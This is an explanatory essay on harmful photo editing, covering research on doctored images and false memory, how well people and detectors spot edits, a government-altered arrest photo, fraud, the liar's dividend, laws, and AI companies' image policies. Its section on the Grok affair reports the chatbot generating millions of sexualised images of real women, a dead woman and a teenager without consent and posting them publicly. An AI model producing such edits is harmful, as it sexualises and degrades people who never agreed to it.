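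Restoration can also introduce visible errors. When Netflix showed an AI-enlarged version of the 1980s sitcom *A Different World*, viewers complained of warped faces and nonsense lettering. Eric Yang, the head of Topaz Labs, told anlen and Cizek that his company's tools generate detail rather than recover it, and he urged caution about using them on evidence. Anlen and Cizek distinguish filling in foliage, which rarely matters, from reconstructing a face.

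A sharper version of a picture makes something up if the same recording could have come from a scene in which the detail was different, and someone will rely on that detail to learn what the scene was like. This is true however modest the request sounded. It is a better test than the subject of the detail, which is a useful clue but doesn't settle every case. For example, a leaf can matter to a botanist trying to identify a plant, while a generated face in the back row of a stadium may matter to nobody.

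By this test, filling in the cloth over the crack is harmless, because nobody will use it to find out what the great-grandmother wore. Her face needs more care. If the crack runs through her mouth, great-grandchildren who never met her may take the invented smile for hers, so the family should keep the damaged print. Sharpening the object in Pretti's hand fails the test completely, because the original frame was too blurred to show what the object was, and people used the edited picture to judge whether he had been a threat.

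The person who requests an edit may not be the one who relies on it. Whoever cleaned up Pretti's portrait may only have wanted a better picture to remember him by, and might reasonably have thought nobody would look closely at the width of his shoulders. Television viewers, who had never met him, then took the portrait as a record of what he looked like.

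## What damage do deceptive edits do?

The image that showed an invented gun in Alex Pretti's hand reached people who were still making up their minds about the shooting. Nobody can say how many of them it persuaded, because nobody knows what they would have believed without it. Psychologists avoid this problem by altering photographs, showing the altered version to some volunteers and the real one to others, and comparing their answers.

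### False memories and false beliefs

An altered photograph can help give people memories of things that never happened. In 2002 Kimberley Wade and three colleagues tested this on 20 students in New Zealand. They used childhood photographs from the students' families to paste each student into a picture of a hot-air balloon ride that the family knew had never taken place. They interviewed the students three times over one to two weeks about this picture and three real ones. If a student remembered nothing about the ride, the interviewer asked them to close their eyes and imagine being in the balloon.

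No student remembered the ride on first seeing the picture. By the third interview, ten remembered at least part of it, and four of the ten described the flight itself. One gave the price and the day of the week, and described their mother taking the photograph from the ground. However, these ten students were on average only 44.5% confident that the invented ride had happened, compared with 91% for the real events they remembered.

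With only 20 students, the true rate of false memories could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, and again nearly half the participants claimed to remember the fake event. The photograph may not be the only cause, since the students also went through repeated questioning and guided imagining.

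Altered news pictures can change how people remember public events, even without such interviews. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) used photographs of two protests. They added crowds to both sides of the famous picture of a man facing a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, and police and aggressive-looking demonstrators to a picture of a peaceful march in Rome in 2003. People who saw the altered Beijing picture were twice as likely to put the turnout above 500,000, according to Slate.

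The Rome picture had a similar effect. Among 187 students, 67% of those who saw the altered version said people had been injured, compared with 34% of those who saw the original, according to the teaching notes *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*. In a second experiment, with 112 older adults, those who saw the altered version were also less willing to join a similar protest.

People may accept a false memory more readily if it suits their politics. In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash describes an experiment with faked pictures of political events, such as President Obama shaking hands with an Iranian president. Nearly half the participants said they remembered the events, especially events that fitted their own views.

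Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested AI edits in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024). They had 200 Americans look through 24 pictures for two minutes, play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then view a second set. Depending on the group, the second set was the same pictures unchanged, the same pictures with half of them altered by AI, or five-second AI videos made from either version. The edits included adding a military vehicle and changing a woman's expression. Participants then answered questions about the originals.

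| What the second set contained | Average number of false memories, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The original pictures again | 2.3 |
| AI videos of the original pictures | 2.8 |
| AI-edited pictures | 3.8 |
| AI videos of the edited pictures | 4.6 |

Edited pictures produced 1.67 times as many false memories as the originals, and videos of edited pictures produced 2.05 times as many. These effects are large relative to the variation between individuals within the groups, at about 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. People who saw the videos of edited pictures were also more confident in their false memories. These effects occurred even though the second set was labeled as AI-enhanced.

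These numbers don't measure how often edited pictures change memories in everyday life. Participants saw each original for about five seconds and had no reason to care about it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a false memory, even if the participant was only answering from the most recent picture. Participants took the test minutes after seeing the edited pictures, so the results don't show whether the errors would have lasted a week.

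The effect could be smaller outside the laboratory, where someone who sees a faked picture of a shooting may also see genuine videos of it or hear from a friend that the picture is false. It could also be larger, because they may see the fake repeatedly, from people they trust. Research on realistic AI fakes does little to settle this. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, included only 22 papers, which measured outcomes as different as false memories, trust in news and body image.

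### How well people spot edits

An edit does less damage if viewers notice it. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) tested whether people notice edits, using photographs that Nightingale had altered by hand. More recent experiments have used AI to make the edits. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) used a model to replace one object in each photograph, and *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) tested people on photographs in which a model had filled in one area.

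Two other studies were mainly about wholly generated pictures. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers to an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports how well people could tell real portraits from generated ones.

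| Experiment | People | Altered or generated pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, first experiment | 707 | Photographs edited by hand | 72% on originals, 60% on edits |
| Nightingale and colleagues, second experiment | 659 | Photographs edited by hand | 58% on originals, 65% on edits |
| Deng | 59 | Photographs with one AI replacement | 49% on edits |
| Nebioglu and colleagues | 153 | Photographs with one AI-filled area | 64% on edits |
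| Roca and colleagues | About 12,500 | Mostly AI-generated images | 62% overall |
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | 1,667 | AI-generated portraits | 86% on real portraits, 85% on generated ones |

People did much better on the portraits than on the edited photographs. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) describes research in which people also judged about five out of six images correctly. One likely reason is that a generated picture can contain mistakes anywhere, while most of an edited photograph is real. But the choice of pictures matters too, because people got only 62% right on the Microsoft quiz, which also used generated pictures.

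These results may also overstate how well people would do today. The portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, which newer generators have replaced, and some of the edits Nebioglu and colleagues used came from a model released in 2022. Participants also knew some of the pictures were fake. In the first experiment by Nightingale and colleagues, the typical participant spent half a minute examining each photograph, which few people do when scrolling through the news.

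Even people who look straight at an edit can miss it. Deng used webcams to track participants' eyes and found that they looked at the altered area in 81% of trials with edited pictures. Larger edits drew more of their gaze, but recognising an edit as fake depended mostly on whether it made sense in the scene. When the model made an implausible replacement, such as swapping a dog on a bed for a toaster rather than a cat, the odds of a correct answer roughly doubled. The study was small, and its figure of 49% covers only edited pictures, so it doesn't show whether people were guessing.

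Tears added to the face of someone under arrest are more like the cat than the toaster, because they take up very little of the picture and don't look out of place.

Detection software does not solve the problem either. Nebioglu and colleagues found that many detectors relied on faint traces that an AI editor leaves across the whole picture, and largely failed to recognise the altered part itself. A detector that scores well on a standard test may therefore still miss a new edit.

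### The crying photograph and the meme defence

The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong was a plausible edit from a trusted source. People who had not seen Kristi Noem's earlier post had nothing to compare it with.

When critics objected, officials did not withdraw the picture. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote that the "memes will continue", and Abigail Jackson, the deputy press secretary, shared a post mocking the criticism, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s use of AI images pushes new boundaries, further eroding public trust*. Schonauer (2026) reported in *Follow-Up* that the National Press Photographers Association responded with a warning about photo manipulation by governments. The White House post on X now carries a note saying the photograph was altered to make Levy Armstrong look distressed, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune.

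Calling the picture a meme implies that viewers understood it as a joke. That is easier to believe of the cartoonish pictures the White House had posted before. David Rand, who studies information at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the purpose of this one was "much more ambiguous". Jokes also usually exaggerate in a way the audience can see. Here the tears were the exaggeration, and viewers could tell only if they already knew that she had not cried.

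Some followers did know, or guessed. The defence assumes that the picture could not mislead them. Nash tested a similar assumption in three experiments. In the first, 203 British adults saw a photograph of the torch relay before the 2012 Olympics. Two of the three groups saw a version in which an artist had added riot police and protesters' placards and changed the runner's expression from jubilant to worried. One of these groups also saw a prominent note on the picture saying it had been Photoshopped.

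The participants then estimated how many of every 1,000 spectators had come to protest. The median answer was 5 among people who saw the real photograph, 35 among those who saw the fake, and 10 among those who saw the fake with the note. Both groups that saw the fake gave reliably higher estimates than the group that saw the real photograph. But the difference between 35 and 10 could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the note helped.

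The other two experiments used a photograph of the 2011 royal wedding and replaced the note with clumsy editing. In the clumsy version, some added figures were the wrong size and a police motorcycle had no front wheel. Across all three experiments, believable fakes raised estimates of the number of protesters by 0.70 standard deviations and obvious fakes by 0.50, a difference that could be due to chance. Nash suggests that seeing images of protesters may make the idea of a protest feel familiar, or bring other protests to mind, even when the viewer knows the picture is fake.

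Levy Armstrong's critics could take this as evidence that people who got the joke may still have pictured her in tears afterwards. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it. They measured beliefs about crowds moments after people saw the picture. Most other beliefs did not change. For instance, the fakes had no reliable effect on how much people supported the royal wedding or wanted to attend a similar event.

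The meme defence fails for everyone who thought the photograph was real. The White House could have made the same joke with an obvious cartoon, without leading anyone to believe she had been photographed crying.

### Ordinary fraud

Many deceptive edits are meant for a single viewer, who is harmed by believing them. A customer might add a crack to a photograph of a new plate and ask for a refund, or a driver might deepen a dent before sending a picture to the insurer. An employee can raise the total on a photographed receipt, and an applicant can replace the face on a scanned identity card. These pictures only have to pass one hurried check by someone who has never seen the plate or the car. They also tend to be plausible, like the replacements that Deng's participants found hardest to recognise.

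Inspecting every picture more closely would not help much. Suppose customers have edited 10 of every 1,000 photographs that an insurer receives, and its staff do as well as participants in the first experiment by Nightingale and colleagues. They would catch 6 of the 10 edits, but would also wrongly suspect 277 of the 990 unedited photographs. Only about 1 in 47 of their suspicions would be correct. Trained staff might do better, but when fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate check flags mostly honest people.

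World Press Photo asks photographers for the original file and the frames taken before and after. The insurer could ask for the same, or send someone to look at the car. A shop may decide that checking a claim for a cheap plate costs more than the refund, so small claims are the easiest to fake.

Counts of this kind of fraud depend heavily on who is counting. An insurer can count only the edits it catches, so its total may rise because it bought better software. Police figures leave out fraud that victims never discover or report, and court records cover only disputes that reach a court. Companies that sell detection tools have a commercial reason to publicise alarming numbers. None of these counts can show what share of all claims depends on an edited picture.

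### Doubting real pictures

Realistic fakes may also make it easier to dismiss real pictures. Someone caught on camera can say the footage is AI-generated, an advantage scholars call the liar's dividend. The Minnesota Star Tribune contrasted the shootings of Good and Pretti with the police killing of George Floyd in the same city in 2020. People argued bitterly about who was at fault in 2020, but in 2026 they also argued about whether the images were real. Hany Farid told the newspaper that officials who mix real and fake pictures lose the public's trust when they later want to be believed.

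Some experiments support this worry. The title of *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action when artificial origin is suspected* gives its main finding. One of its experiments, with 1,533 Americans, compared a written appeal for action with the same appeal beside a realistic AI picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane. If suspicion itself reduces support, a genuine photograph of a flood could also reduce it when people suspect the photograph is artificial. But all the disaster pictures were artificial, and people who suspected an unlabelled one may have been less sympathetic to climate action from the start.

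Asking people to look for edits may also make them doubt more originals. In their second experiment, Nightingale and colleagues told participants to mark where each photograph might have been edited, even if they thought it hadn't been. These participants called 42% of the untouched photographs altered, compared with 28% in the first experiment. The second experiment also used different photographs, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

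What people say about their own suspicion can be misleading. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), one group judged everyday pictures and another judged pictures of special scenarios. When asked what they would choose if they could not decide, 70% of the first group and 89% of the second said "AI-generated". Yet in the test, 61% of the first group's answers and 70% of the second's were "real", because both groups recognised about 80% of the real pictures and also mistook many AI pictures for real.

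Few of the federal judges surveyed had seen a litigant challenge a picture or recording as a deepfake. But courts can demand evidence for the accusation, as Iowa's Supreme Court did, whereas people on social media can dismiss a video as fake without giving any.

The evidence so far suggests that people still accept most real pictures but can be persuaded to doubt particular ones. This is most serious for someone whose only evidence is a single photograph. Levy Armstrong had a long video of her arrest, and several people had filmed Pretti's killing. A tenant with one picture of a flooded kitchen may have no other evidence if the landlord says AI made it.

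## Which edits harm people even when nobody is deceived?

If a stranger alters a woman's photograph to show her naked, the picture can harm her even when every viewer knows that the body is invented. A fake dent in a photograph, by contrast, does no harm to an insurer who knows it is fake. *AI Abuse Using Grok Shows Why Legal Protections Have Completely Fallen Behind*, by SWGfL, a British charity whose helpline supports victims, says that the distress is real even though the images are not.

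A test based only on truth would miss these edits. As with Levy Armstrong's tears, labeling the change as AI-made would not undo the wrong.

### The Grok undressing affair

In late 2025, users of X began replying to other people's photographs with instructions to the Grok account, such as "put her in a bikini". Grok posted the edited version in the same public thread. Readers could see the original, the request and the result, so few of them can have been deceived.

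Requests to Grok surged after 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Some showed women drenched in fluid or holding sex toys. One woman wrote about her image, "I didn't give you my permission."

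Other edits were cruel as well as sexual. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes edits that put a bikini on the corpse of Renee Good, whom an ICE agent had just killed in Minneapolis, and a swastika bikini on a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, found a thread in which users replied to a teenager's picture of herself by asking Grok to sexualise her, dress her in an SS uniform and turn her into an "obese orc with Down syndrome". Grok complied each time. Plain requests were enough, as AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) points out.

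Three teams estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. One was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The Decoder reports its sample figures in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Who counted | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Google's Gemini classified them; a manual check of 100 confirmed the proportions | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
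| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; people checked a selection | At least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted classification | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of an estimated 4.6 million |

CCDH's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. CCDH also counted anyone in swimwear as sexualised. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from 101 such images in the sample. With so few, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH judged every age correctly.

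None of these counts measures consent, because people can ask for a bikini picture of themselves. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were to someone else's post, but this includes replies that only asked Grok a question. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin came closer to measuring consent by reading the requests. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of roughly 500 posts asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. That sample is small, and the result depends on how the researcher found the posts.

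X restricted the feature in steps. Around 8 January it limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. AI Forensics criticised X for making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. By 13 or 14 January, fewer than 10% of the account's images showed people in minimal clothing. X then announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothes. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok did not act on most requests for bikinis after that, but it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

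These limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Some of the people shown may have been invented, so this isn't a count of victims. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok still sexualised people even when users told it those people had not consented.

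Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the deepfakes had broken privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February it decided that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act covers AI images that users share on a social network, but not some chatbots that communicate only with the person using them. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had still not decided whether X had broken the law, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).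 Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Consent, dignity, privacy and intimidation

Critics of these edits appeal to several different wrongs, including lack of consent. This explains why Musk's bikini picture was harmless while the same edit wronged women who had not asked for it. But lack of consent doesn't by itself make an edit wrong. Tourists erase strangers from beach photographs without asking them, and cartoonists draw ministers without permission. Consent matters much more when an edit exposes or sexualises someone's body. Even then it is not always enough, because a child cannot validly consent to a sexual picture.

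The edit of Renee Good's body is easier to explain as an offence against dignity. She could no longer give consent or feel distress, and viewers knew that she had not died in a bikini, but the edit still turned her killing into a sexual joke that her family might see. Dignity also covers non-sexual edits, such as the SS uniform or the tears added to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face. But the concept is vague, since a president drawn as a pig could also complain of indignity.

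An edit may violate a woman's privacy even if, like a generated nude, it reveals nothing about her real body. AI Forensics gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. The hair is invented, but she has lost control over how strangers see her. Data protection law can apply to such edits because they use a person's photograph, which is personal information, even if the result is false. In June 2026 Jess Asato, a British MP, sued Musk's company for misuse of private information over fake sexualised pictures of her. Her case may test whether an invented body can count as private.

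A photograph edited to undress a woman can intimidate her only if she finds out about it. When a stranger posts the edit under her original photograph, she learns what may happen the next time she posts, and she may decide not to. A man who makes the same picture on his phone and never shows it to anyone does not intimidate her, but he has still used her body sexually without her consent, and the file may leak. People who object only to intimidation could accept a law that bans only sharing such pictures, while people who object to the sexual use itself have a reason to ban making them too.

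### Making, sharing and supplying

The main laws in the EU, the United States and the UK intervene at different points.

| Law | Making the picture | Sharing it | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ban | Covers use of the system, but the Act exempts individuals' purely personal use from users' duties | Not covered | Covered |
| US Take It Down Act | Not covered | Covers publishing and threats to publish | Not covered |
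| Criminal law in England and Wales | Covers making and asking someone else to make it | Covered | Ministers announced plans for a ban in January 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Not covered | Requires platforms to limit it | Not covered as such |

The EU ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation", so agreeing to one edit does not permit another. A separate provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

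A company can still sell a general image editor in the EU if it has adequate safeguards against this material, including abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible there a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A day is too soon to judge the ban, but sites run by anonymous operators abroad will be harder to fine than X.

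The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But the Act covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture. Coverage therefore still depends partly on whether a fake could deceive someone, although crude fakes can humiliate people too.

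In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since 2024. Making one, or asking someone else to, became a crime in early 2026. The ban on asking matters because some people post photographs online and ask others to digitally undress the people in them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a request board on the forum 4chan, found that these requests extend well beyond famous people. Anonymity, missing platform data and national borders can hinder prosecutions, according to IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

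The EU and US definitions require an image to show intimate body parts or sexual acts, so most images produced by the request that made the affair notorious, "put her in a bikini", appear to fall outside both. British law also covers some images of people in underwear. AI Forensics wants laws to cover a broader range of intimate images, including those edited to remove a hijab. In April 2026, Canadian MPs extended a bill to "nearly nude" AI images but voted down a proposal to add images of people in humiliating contexts, such as covered in blood or bruises.

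Lawmakers have some reason to be cautious, because a criminal ban on every edit that puts someone in a swimsuit without their asking could cover a teasing picture that a friend would laugh at. Companies can set a stricter rule for their editing tools, since refusing a request harms a user much less than a conviction would.

### Satire and degradation

Satire often depends on viewers knowing that the picture is fake. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of Jerry Falwell, a well-known preacher, partly because nobody could reasonably have taken it as fact. The best defence for critics who mock a public figure can therefore be that the picture is obviously fake. That defence is much weaker for the sexualised picture of a teenager, who had no public role to criticise.

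One useful test is whether an edit comments on something its target has said or done. A picture edited to show a minister asleep in a flooded street mocks her response to the flood. By contrast, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes a picture of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini with white fluid on her head. That picture doesn't comment on her policies, and someone could make the same one of any woman.

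But a company that required every joke to make a good political point would have to judge humour. It could instead refuse realistic sexualised pictures of real people, including politicians, and allow ridicule through costumes, cartoons and exaggeration. That rule would block some satire that courts would protect, but satirists would still have many other ways to make their point.

Racial degradation can be harder to recognise because the edit may be small. In June 1994, TIME magazine put a darkened version of O. J. Simpson's police photograph on its cover after his arrest on murder charges. Newsweek ran the undarkened photograph the same week, so anyone at a newsstand could compare the two. TIME described its cover as a photo-illustration and denied any racial intent, but critics said it made a Black defendant look more sinister.

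News agencies allow moderate darkening as an ordinary adjustment, and darkening a street or a sky would not usually insult anyone. But darkening Simpson's face recalled an old stereotype linking dark skin with crime, even though the image was credited as a photo-illustration.

### Retouched bodies

Models in advertisements have often agreed to let a retoucher slim their waists or smooth their skin. The people at risk are viewers, who may compare their own bodies with the retouched ones. Slimming a waist is a substantive alteration, though advertisers may call it cosmetic.

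Since October 2017, France has required the words "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) on commercial pictures in which software has made a model's figure thinner or fuller. An advertiser who leaves them out risks a fine of €37,500, or up to 30% of what the advertisement cost. Norway's law, in force since July 2022, requires a label for changes to a body's shape, size or skin, including in influencers' paid posts. Smoothing a model's skin therefore requires a label in Norway but not under the French decree.

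Both laws permit the retouching and rely on the label to protect viewers. *Reality Check* (Slater, Tiggemann and colleagues, 2012), an early trial, found that women who saw fashion pictures with warning labels were less dissatisfied with their bodies than women who saw them without labels.

Later research mostly failed to confirm this. *Disclaimer Labels on Fashion Magazine Advertisements* (Tiggemann and colleagues, 2013) found no general benefit. Women who often compared their looks with other people's even seemed to feel worse when a label named the altered body parts, such as the thighs or waist, possibly because it directed their attention there. *Labels to Prevent the Detrimental Effects of Media on Body Image* (Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers, 2020) pooled the available trials and found little support for using labels to protect viewers.

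A woman can know that a waist in a photo is fake and still wish hers looked like it. The trials measured feelings soon after people saw a few pictures, so they can't rule out slower effects. They also can't show whether the laws lead advertisers to retouch less to avoid the label. Less retouching could help viewers even if the label does not.

### What the professional codes add

The codes' rules on altering content don't rank these harms, but other professional duties address them more directly. The NPPA tells photojournalists to treat all subjects with respect and dignity, and to show compassion to victims of crime or tragedy. By that standard, the edit of Renee Good's body would be wrong regardless of who believed it.

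Medical journals offer a procedure for consent. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, tells authors to get written consent before publishing a picture of an identifiable patient. The patient should also see the manuscript first, so that they consent to a particular use, much as the EU ban requires. The committee warns that masking a patient's eyes does not adequately hide who they are.

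Journalists must be able to publish a true picture of a minister being arrested even if the minister finds it humiliating, so a duty to respect subjects cannot give all of them a veto. The NPPA's code leaves that judgement to photographers and editors, who have a public interest to weigh and a reputation to lose. Neither constraint applies to someone who uses a phone to make a classmate appear naked in a photograph. Medical consent rules are more precise, but they assume that a journal can contact the patient and wait for a signature. An editing system that receives a stranger's photograph usually has no way to reach the person in it.

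## How do AI companies' rules compare with the professional codes?

A news agency can drop a photographer who breaks its rules, and a journal can reject a paper. An AI company's customers are mostly strangers who have accepted its terms of use. One usage policy has to cover their edits to family snapshots, advertisements and film stills, as well as to pictures that other people will rely on.

Five AI companies' policies, all in force in late 2026, take different approaches to harmful image edits. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024. xAI's rules for Grok now appear under the name SpaceXSI, and the current version (SpaceXSI, 2026) took effect on 14 August 2026. Adobe (2026), the maker of Photoshop, updated its guidelines for generative features on 15 May. Black Forest Labs' *Usage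 Policy* (2026), revised on 4 August, also applies to models that people can download and run on their own computers.

| Company | On deception | On real people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | No use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" |
| Google | No "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions"; several narrower rules cover only acts done "in order to deceive" | No non-consensual intimate imagery, harassment or insults |
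| SpaceXSI | No falsifying or "materially misrepresenting" documents, evidence or other information | No "undressing or nudifying real persons"; no portraying anyone in "a false light" |
| Adobe | No spreading deceptive content "that could lead to real-world harm" | No violating privacy or publicity rights |
| Black Forest Labs | No false picture "likely to deceive a reasonable viewer" without disclosure | No sexual, degrading or misleading depiction without "verified, documented, and informed consent" |

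The edit of Nekima Levy Armstrong's face shows how much the wording of a company's rules matters. Google bans deceptive actions in general, but its rules on impersonation and on passing off generated content as human work depend on intent. The White House called its picture a meme, so anyone applying an intent test would have to decide what its staff meant. Black Forest Labs' test is only whether a picture is likely to deceive a reasonable viewer, and this one was. Adobe's rule also requires that the picture could cause harm. The risk of prejudicing jurors, which her lawyer raised, would probably meet that requirement, but a fake picture of a senator on a beach might not.

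Black Forest Labs also comes closest to separating the harm of misleading viewers from the harm of wronging the person depicted. Its policy lets users remedy a deceptive picture by disclosing the edit. But they need a real person's consent to depict them realistically in a degrading way, and the policy doesn't offer disclosure as an alternative.

The rules that xAI (2025) put into effect in January 2025 did not include SpaceXSI's current ban on undressing people. The nearest rule banned depicting people "in a pornographic manner", which doesn't clearly cover showing someone in a bikini. The current rule also forbids altering a real person's image to show them in "an intimate or sexual context", which would cover many of the edits Grok made in January 2026.

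### OpenAI's rules on pictures of other people

OpenAI's likeness clause applies only if the depicted person has not consented and the result could confuse people about what is authentic. The edit that added tears to Levy Armstrong's photograph meets both conditions, and the word "could" means nobody has to prove the editor's intent. The clause would allow an obvious cartoon of her crying. It would also allow a brighter copy of the real photograph, which would not mislead anyone about her.

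The clause does not cover every harmful edit. A claimant may consent to having a fake injury added to their picture for an insurer, and an edited photograph of an empty flooded street contains nobody's likeness. In both cases OpenAI would have to rely on its separate ban on deceit and fraud. The bikini edits on X are harder to classify. Few readers of the original threads were confused about whether the pictures were real, but someone who later found an edited picture on its own might be. OpenAI also bans harassment and "non-consensual intimate content", but the policy doesn't define "intimate".

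OpenAI's rule also does not define "confuse authenticity". If a man smooths a pimple on a friend's chin without asking her, viewers will take the result for an ordinary photograph and be wrong about her skin. Read literally, the rule forbids this, though OpenAI probably did not have such edits in mind.

An earlier OpenAI policy, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated on 22 July 2025, said that users "may not edit images or videos that depict any real individual" without explicit consent. It made no exception for harmless edits, so a user who wanted to protect a stranger by blurring his face would have needed the stranger's permission.

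The same guidance was less strict about generated images. ChatGPT could often create a picture of a public figure, such as a senator, from a typed description unless that person had filled in a form to opt out. A user still needed the senator's consent to crop a real photograph of her.

The July guidance no longer seems to be in force. A copy remains on a mirror site, but in mid-November 2026 the guidance was missing from *Terms & policies*, OpenAI's list of current documents, which still included a companion page about Operator, another OpenAI product. In October 2025 OpenAI had also moved to a single set of usage policies for all its products, which probably made the separate image rules redundant. The evidence is indirect, because the policy's changelog doesn't record a withdrawal and OpenAI doesn't always update its documents promptly. Its service terms still contain rules for Sora, a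 video app it closed in April 2026.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also keep a rule close to the July one. Users may not use the company's image features to "reproduce the likeness of any person without express consent". A generative editor redraws the whole picture, so any edit arguably reproduces the likeness of everyone in it.

OpenAI's practical advice is looser. *Creating images with ChatGPT* (April 2026) tells people generating images of real people to make sure they have permission. The company's instructions for uploading and editing a photograph, in *Images in ChatGPT*, don't require consent. Someone who wants to brighten a picture of her brother could reasonably conclude from these documents either that she needs his express consent or that she needn't ask him.

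### Ten edits under four sets of rules

The table below compares the rules on ten edits for a news photographer who offers the result as a photograph, a scientist who publishes it as a research figure, and a forensic examiner who keeps the original and logs every step. The last column covers an ordinary customer who has no wish to deceive or humiliate anyone. Where a code doesn't mention an edit by name, the entry is based on the code's general rules.

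| Edit | News | Science | Forensics | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness | Yes, in moderation | Yes, across the whole image | Yes, even if pale areas lose detail | Yes |
| Crop | Yes, if it removes nothing important | Yes, but many journals want the uncropped image too | Yes, with the full original available | Yes |
| Dust removal | Yes | Best avoided | Yes, if it hides no relevant detail | Yes |
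| Blemish removal | No | No, if it erases a specific feature | No, if the mark could help identify someone | Yes |
| Blurring a bystander | Usually no | Consent or a crop is safer | Yes, on a copy | Yes |
| Removing an object | No | No | Only to reveal what is behind it, such as filtering out a window screen | Yes |
| Generative upscaling | No | Not if it adds features; journals also restrict AI images | Not as evidence of the added detail | Yes |
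| Colourising | No | Yes, if declared | No, if someone may rely on the colours | Yes |
| Changing an expression | No | No | No | Depends on consent and realism |
| Adding an object | No | No | No | Yes |

Black Forest Labs' test is whether a reasonable viewer would be deceived, so a customer who means no harm may still need to disclose some of the edits marked "yes".

All four groups allow brightening and cropping, within limits. They start to disagree over removing dust, which scientists should usually leave alone. OpenAI warns on its help page that edits "may extend beyond the area you selected", so even permitted dust removal could break AP's rules if someone does it with a generative editor.

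The companies are more permissive about blemishes than the professional codes are because many customers are retouching their own portraits. Whether a blemish matters depends on what the picture is for. Removing a mole from a holiday photograph is harmless, but a dermatologist who received the edited picture might miss a cancer. News photographers don't have to make this judgment because they aren't allowed to remove blemishes.

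The companies' approach to blurring a bystander's face seems better than the news agencies', since a visible blur misleads nobody. But OpenAI's July 2025 rule was worse than AP's on this point, because it required finding the bystander and asking permission, which AP's rare exceptions don't require.

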